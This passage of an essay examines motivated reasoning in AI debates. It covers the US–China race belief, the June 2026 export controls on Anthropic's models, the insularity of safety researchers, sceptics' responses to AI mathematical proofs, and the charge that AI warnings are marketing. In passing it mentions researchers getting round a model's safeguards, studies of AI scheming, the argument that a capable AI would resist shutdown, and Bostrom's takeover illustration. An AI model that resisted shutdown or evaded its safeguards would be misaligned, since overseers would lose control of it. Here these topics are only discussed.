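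Critics of the AI race often cite this history, but officials can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a year in which the CIA thought it would most probably have one by the middle of 1953. The evidence about Chinese AI is also better than a count of aircraft at an air show, since anyone can download Chinese models and test them. But satellites can't photograph intentions or algorithms, so the belief that Beijing wants to be first will be harder to correct than the belief that the Soviets had hundreds of missiles.

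### How the race belief travelled

The belief that the US is in an AI race with China has spread in both directions between companies and government. According to Transformer, American fears rose sharply in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. If he was right, Altman's claim was strategic speech. Nine years later, there is no public sign of such a project.

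In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. Defence companies cited the same threat when they asked for more military spending on AI. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in such spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some of its officials feared that whoever built AGI first would gain an irreversible lead.

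The best-known statement of that fear is *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that AI systems could then do AI research themselves and quickly produce superintelligence. He thought the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that American laboratories had such poor security that they were close to handing their secrets to China. He expected the US government to take charge of the project eventually. Unlike officials who treat every lead as something to protect, he wanted a wide lead partly so that America could slow down when safety required it.

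Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI; he did not say that China was already racing. His prediction is difficult to score because he can always say that it has not happened yet, and because a public essay claiming that superintelligence decides wars may help make it come true. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Critics complained that the commission gave no substantial evidence of a comparable Chinese project.

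Shortly after publishing the essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. This is good evidence that he sincerely expected a huge build-out of AI, since he and his clients would lose money if it did not happen. It is not much evidence either way on whether he is right about China, because the same shares could rise without a Chinese rival. He reached his view before the fund existed, so the fund cannot explain how he came to hold it, but it does give him a reason to keep it.

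The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent of the article in The Wire China. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. The article is slightly more credible because it criticises projects that Transformer's own funder supported. But the links it describes between investors, think tanks and officials do not show who persuaded whom, because a government that already feared China would naturally hire people who agreed.

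Critics and the more careful defenders of the race belief disagree less than their language suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries will compete over AI, as they do over much else. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, grants that the competition and the risks are real, but questions whether there is a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. Amodei, who defends the race belief, wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". A defender can make that case without claiming that Beijing is aiming at AGI today. If AI turns out to decide wars, a country with strong companies and a huge industrial base could change its aims quickly, and by then the lead would matter a great deal.

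### Coalitions and their opponents

The belief that America is in a race with China survived a change of president that reversed much of the policy built on it. Biden's officials wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, Sacks argued that America would win by getting the world to run on its technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than to push China into making its own. Industry split the same way, though both sides still wanted America to stay ahead. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei said in September 2025 that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted to get American technology out into the world.

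The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework in the late 1980s, later with Hank Jenkins-Smith, to explain this kind of pattern. A coalition is a group of officials, legislators, companies, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate their efforts, often for a decade or more. The framework sorts their beliefs into three layers:

- Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with security. They hardly ever change.
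- Policy core beliefs concern one field: what the main problem is, how serious it is, and who should deal with it. They usually change only over many years or after a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government.
- Secondary beliefs cover particular rules, budgets and tools. People revise these fairly readily when evidence goes against them.

On this account, "we must beat China" is a policy core belief and "we should ban this chip" is a secondary one, so people who see evidence that a chip ban is failing will adjust the ban before they question the need to beat China.

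Sabatier and two colleagues also described a "devil shift" in 1987, after studying a long dispute over development around Lake Tahoe. People involved judged their opponents' motives and conduct more harshly than others did and tended to overestimate their opponents' power, which gave each side a reason to fight harder.

The devil shift only partly fits the AI race. In American warnings about China and the *Global Times*' talk of containment, each side assumes the worst about the other's motives. But Bessent described a weak opponent in his remark about chips, and Trump constantly says America is winning. American officials may be exaggerating China's hostility more than its abilities. Researchers could test this by asking Chinese policy advisers how soon they expect AGI and how much it matters to their government, then asking American officials to guess their answers.

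Nobody seems to have published a full study applying the framework to the race belief, although the notice for BISA's conference panel *US-China Tech Race* (2025) lists it among the approaches its speakers would use. Network analysis of the debate could help answer the question that Transformer leaves open. Researchers would use speeches, testimony and lobbying documents to record who made each claim about China and when, then check whether new claims usually appear first among companies or among officials. They would miss private meetings, where much of the persuading probably happens.

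### The restrictions of June 2026

The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI. In May 2026, Trump postponed an order that would have set up "a voluntary framework" for companies to share new models with the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). He signed an order on 2 June, with a clause stating that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing.

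Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

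On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July, nineteen days after the ban, and the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch about a week later. Both the progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the free-market Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the result licensing in practice.

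Officials may have learned from new evidence. The process that led to the June order began in April, when Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. That evidence supported a conclusion the administration disliked. But people who have changed their minds can normally say what they now believe. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and refused to publish it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, said in July that a formal licensing regime was "never, never going to happen under President Trump" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2*).

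Pressure explains the timing better. Officials had a warning from a major cloud company about a model already on sale. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that one official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), saying that officials gave no details in their first call and simply asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic also said that the flaws the model had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

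Expedience is the least flattering explanation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The export controls could have been another way to punish it.

The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking security worries and a grudge against Anthropic are equally likely to explain the ban. If officials worried about security had a 60% chance of also restricting OpenAI's next model, and officials with a grudge had only a 20% chance, the restriction on OpenAI should raise the observer's confidence in the security explanation to 75%. But officials with a grudge might also have restricted OpenAI to avoid looking vindictive. If that makes their chance 40%, the observer's confidence should rise only to 60%.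 Officials could also have had both motives, if they were really alarmed about security and had less patience with a company they already disliked.

The episode also suggests that officials believe America has some time to spare in the race with China, whatever they say in speeches. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Krishnan said only that holding models back for several weeks would "probably be bad for American innovation". Officials who thought that a few weeks could lose the race would hardly have held back models from two leading companies. But they delayed only the models' release and did not stop either company from training the next one, so they have not shown that they would accept a pause in development.

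Sabatier's framework seems to fit what happened, since the administration kept its goal of beating China and changed its methods. But it fits a little too easily, because an analyst could have called opposition to licensing a core belief of this administration before June, then called it secondary afterward because it gave way. To test the framework, analysts have to classify beliefs before seeing which ones change. Anyone who now classifies opposition to formal licensing as a core belief is predicting that the next alarming model will lead to another improvised restriction, and that Trump will not ask Congress for a licensing law.

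## Applying the tests to safety researchers, critics and sceptics

People outside AI companies and governments also have reasons to hold on to their beliefs. A campaigner who has spent ten years raising money to prevent extinction would find it painful to conclude that extinction is very unlikely. A professor known for pointing out chatbots' mistakes has a reputation to lose if the mistakes stop. Any fact that counts as evidence of a developer's bias must also count as evidence of bias when it is true of the developer's critics.

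*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the belief that AI will probably kill everyone. The founders of Mechanize, a company that openly tries to speed AI up, published it in November 2025. Some readers replied that the founders stood to get rich from AI. That is true, but the essay's main targets were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which depends on donors who fear AI. Matthew Barnett answered that he had publicly doubted the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky has a similar defence, since he was warning about AI long before it paid him well. Anyone who accepts this defence from one of them should accept it from the other and return to the arguments about AI.

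Yampolskiy mostly ignores the rule. He attributes scepticism about AI risk to conflicts of interest, ignorance of the literature, the wrong expertise, and the threat that superintelligence poses to people's self-worth. He compares sceptics to people who deny climate change, and suggests ways to reduce the number of sceptics. He never asks what might make worried people overestimate the danger.

His point about expertise has some merit, because someone can build AI systems without having studied how they might fail. But safety researchers are not neutral either, since many chose the field because they were already worried. The linguist Emily Bender makes the opposite complaint in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the media believe whatever people in the industry tell them and put critics in a "sceptics box". Both are arguing about who should judge, and each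 would choose a group that tends to agree with them.

### Safety researchers and campaigners

Many safety researchers get their income, friends and sense of purpose from the same small community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The foundation has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. In the San Francisco area, researchers at non-profits often have close friends and partners at the companies they study. The founder of METR, an AI evaluator, and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. Sceptics might reasonably want a second evaluator to confirm METR's findings, though these ties don't make the findings wrong.

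These interests do not all favour high estimates of risk. Safety researchers who hope to work with AI companies have a reason not to offend them. *What just happened?*, a critique from inside the safety community, says the community hardly ever criticised these companies until recently. A capable researcher who decided the danger was small could also earn more by building AI. Money is therefore a weak explanation for most researchers' worry. Fear of losing their friends and their purpose would probably be a stronger reason not to change their minds.

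The best-known study of the community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It argues that four of the community's activities reinforce each other: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A typical recruit might join a student group, read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company because of what she has read, and spend her evenings reading safety research on the same forums. By then, nearly everyone whose opinion of AI she respects may have followed the same path.

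Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community spreads its beliefs, which leaves open whether those beliefs are true, since medical students also learn from people who agree with each other. The important question is whether outsiders can check the community's results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can challenge their work.

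Safety researchers often skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". The delay is a good reason to publish early, but researchers can still get a hostile review afterwards.

One group of researchers has compared studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language research of 50 years ago. They warn that worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour, as those scientists did with apes. The risk is real, but company research has an opposite bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Someone who corrected only for researchers' fears could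 therefore underestimate the risks of AI.

Some effective altruists argue that a worldview centred on superintelligence has crowded out others. People who hold it treat rising scores on capability tests as strong evidence of danger, but the scores are much less alarming to someone who doubts that a very capable AI would try to take over. Those who find the worldview convincing join the field, become senior and fund research that fits it, so newcomers may not hear any other and may come to assume that anyone who disagrees has not read the arguments or is in denial.

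Defenders point to changes in the field's research and funding. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that the field has responded to criticism by expanding to include work on governance and the wider systems in which people use AI. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, so researchers no longer depend on one donor. But governments recruit from the same circle, which weakens the funding argument. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the organisation that METR grew out of and later became head of safety at the US government's AI centre.

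People who hold this worldview do revise some of their beliefs. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could plausibly match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work by 2027. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team estimated a year later that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected, and moved the likely date to between 2029 and 2032. Later dates make the project's warnings less urgent, so this change went against its interests. But the team changed its mind about when powerful AI would arrive, not about whether it would be dangerous.

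The other side can be hard to test too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, once asked the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor how he expected the future to unfold. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan later wrote that such scenarios are meaningful only within Kokotajlo's worldview. They may be right that detailed stories about the future are misleading, but a person who declines to describe the future gives others fewer predictions to check.

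### Sceptics of AI progress

People who doubted AI companies' claims were often right in 2025. In October an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that the model had only found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake. The computer scientist Cal Newport was also right that AI agents disappointed that year. His *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes an agent that spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu.

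Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known sceptic, makes predictions with deadlines. In *Review of past predictions* (Marcus, 2025), he correctly predicted that there would be no artificial general intelligence that year, contrary to Elon Musk's guess. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He scored them himself, and some of his judgements, such as whether agents were "reliable", depend on how strict the scorer is.

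Then AI started solving famous problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier. In September another produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. In October OpenAI released 722 papers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

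To tell whether sceptics revised their claims or moved the standard, we need to compare what they said before and after AI passed a test. Sceptics revise when they change the claim or become less confident in it. They move the standard when they replace a test that AI has passed with a harder one and stay just as confident. Sceptics who ask for the same thing before and after have done neither.

As one would hope, Bloom rejected OpenAI's false claim in 2025 and, after reviewing the real result in May, credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience".

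After ChatGPT appeared, the economist Joshua Gans assured worried journalists that it would not be the end for them. He revised that view in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (Gans, 2026), where he expected that within a year or so nearly every knowledge worker would face the kind of disruption mathematicians were facing. The journalist Jesse Singal, who was never a firm sceptic, writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) that using Claude every day has made him less sympathetic to people who call AI hype.

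Many mathematicians accepted the new proofs but complained that people learned little from them. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians had already said that they wanted understanding, so this complaint did not introduce a new standard. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require new mathematics.

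Marcus is a harder case. He called the May result "clearly impressive" but published an email from Newport that gave reasons to discount it, including that human mathematicians had extracted the proof from the model's long transcript (Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). In October he complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or its failure rate, and said the system could be a real step towards general intelligence or have "no generality whatsoever" (Marcus, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, 2026). He called the Riemann Hypothesis proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that both had relied on Lean (Marcus, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, 2026).

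Each objection is fair, but the objections change with the result. *Slopocalypse*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, notes that OpenAI used simple prompts on about 4,000 problems for the October release, so human guidance can't explain much of that release. OpenAI reported results on 372 of the problems, or about 9%, which partly answers Marcus's question about the failure rate.

Marcus's main claim has not changed, though. He says he predicted in 2024 that AI would make more progress where computers can check the answers, as in mathematics, than elsewhere. That prediction has held up so far. His critics could prove him wrong by finding equally large advances in fields such as medicine, where nothing like Lean can check the answers. Marcus could help by naming an advance that would count against his prediction and a date by which he does not expect it.

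Other sceptics did worse. A woman who called herself a physics student, but had left her programme in 2017, said that she had found a fatal flaw in the Riemann proof. Accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread her claim, and Singal writes that Marcus helped amplify her claims too. The groups that maintain Lean and its main library had full confidence in the proof. Careful scrutiny by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge was more productive. The team showed that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version is a valid solution.

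Some writers have accepted the mathematics but questioned its importance. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the breakthroughs do not currently matter to ordinary people's lives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). They could both be right, since the Defector article's claim is only about the present.

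People worried about AI also took the Riemann proof as support for their views. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky wrote that it was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI, and that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. The proof shows that AI is advancing faster than forecasters thought. But in the best-known story linking the hypothesis to catastrophe, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it, which Claude did not need to do. Bostrom was illustrating a danger rather than making a forecast, so this barely counts against him, but the proof is not strong evidence for his fears either.

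A few people have offered bets. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a wager on AI's effects over the next three years (deBoer, *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*). He said that he would believe extreme claims about AI only when someone could show him the effects now. On its own, that rule would stop him taking any warning seriously until the harm had happened, but the wager commits him to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

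In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), the economist Bryan Caplan bets against the end of the world by giving the pessimist, Greg Colburn, $250 up front. Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%. Someone who put it at 10% would expect to repay $450 and should refuse. Caplan also asks why pessimists don't borrow as much as they can. Like the question about pensions, this is hard to answer only for people who are nearly certain of doom. Caplan also sacrifices little by risking $250.

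### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. John Thickstun of Cornell called OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face primarily a public-relations story, according to Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*. He said OpenAI had been telling people since 2019 that its technology was dangerous, to suggest that it was powerful, worth investing in and deserving of special treatment from regulators.

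Critics disagree about what AI companies want from governments. *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Ahmadzai, 2026) argues that they are stirring up panic to invite regulation that protects the powerful. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) argues that they talk about safety to avoid binding laws. Each claim could be true of different companies, but anyone who believes both about the same company can treat any law, or the lack of one, as proof that they are right. A fair test would be to predict which clauses a company will support and then read its lobbying papers.

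Scott Alexander replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He divides the charge into three stories: that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, to distract people from present harms, or to get regulators to ban their competitors. He considers all three clearly false.

He first argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers, who were mostly academics, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who began campaigning in 2023. He also points to people who made sacrifices to speak out. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

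Alexander's examples are less independent of each other than they look. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton used to work at Google. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Jacob Coxon all worked at OpenAI. Bengio and the survey are better evidence. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so his reputation depends partly on AI being dangerous.

His second argument is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who was not working in technology, joined Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of the danger of superintelligence that fills a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg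 Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

Amodei voiced his fears about AI years before he had anything to sell, which is strong evidence that he did not invent the danger to sell Claude. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an executive who really fears AI has a 40% chance of having said so that early, and one who is pretending has a 2% chance, the likelihood ratio is 20. An observer who had thought the two equally likely should now be about 95% confident that Amodei is sincere.

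But sincere people can practise strategic speech by choosing when to give a warning and what remedy to attach to it. Former congressman Adam Kinzinger objects to this in *AI Could Be Dangerous* (Kinzinger). He takes the danger seriously and does not claim that anyone staged the events of September, but he finds it convenient that Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed on a solution within days of Coxon's resignation. Amodei's statements in 2013 have no bearing on that objection. Kinzinger also thinks Altman's predictions helped cause the public backlash against data centres, so if the warnings were marketing, they also harmed the industry.

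Alexander's evidence is consistent with the leaders being right about the danger. It is also consistent with selection, because Amodei was talking to people who feared superintelligence before he worked on AI, and later founded a company that attracts such people.

Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. Amodei's wealth can't have caused a fear he had in 2013, but people can have motives besides money. Prospect suggests that the industry has come to believe a flattering myth that AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses. Even someone without a company might enjoy being among the few who understand the world's most important problem. Alexander's evidence also concerns only the danger of AI, not whether Amodei's company should be building it.

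The argument from early statements should also apply to people Alexander disagrees with. He remarks in passing that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun was dismissing the danger long before he founded it, so the company did not create his opinion. His early statements are still weaker evidence of independent judgment than Amodei's from 2013, because he worked for Meta at the time.

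### When an accusation of bias is useful

It makes sense to ask about people's motives when we have to rely on their word. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. As long as outsiders cannot read the proof, OpenAI's wish to beat Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about the claim. Anthropic had just as much to gain from the Riemann proof, but its motives no longer matter because anyone can download the code and check it.

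Most claims about AI risk fall between those readers can assess for themselves and those they must take on trust. Readers can assess the argument that a very capable AI would resist shutdown, but they may have to trust a company's account of what its unreleased model did. An accusation of bias is relevant to the company's account but almost useless against the argument. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz complains that opponents of AI safety were attacking everyone associated with it, particularly effective altruists. Effective altruists may well be insular, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a model was safe to release.

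A foundation that suspects its researchers cannot afford to change their minds could, without accusing anyone, promise a year's pay to any of them who concludes that the danger from AI is small and publishes the reasons. A developer could make the same promise to employees who conclude that the company should close.
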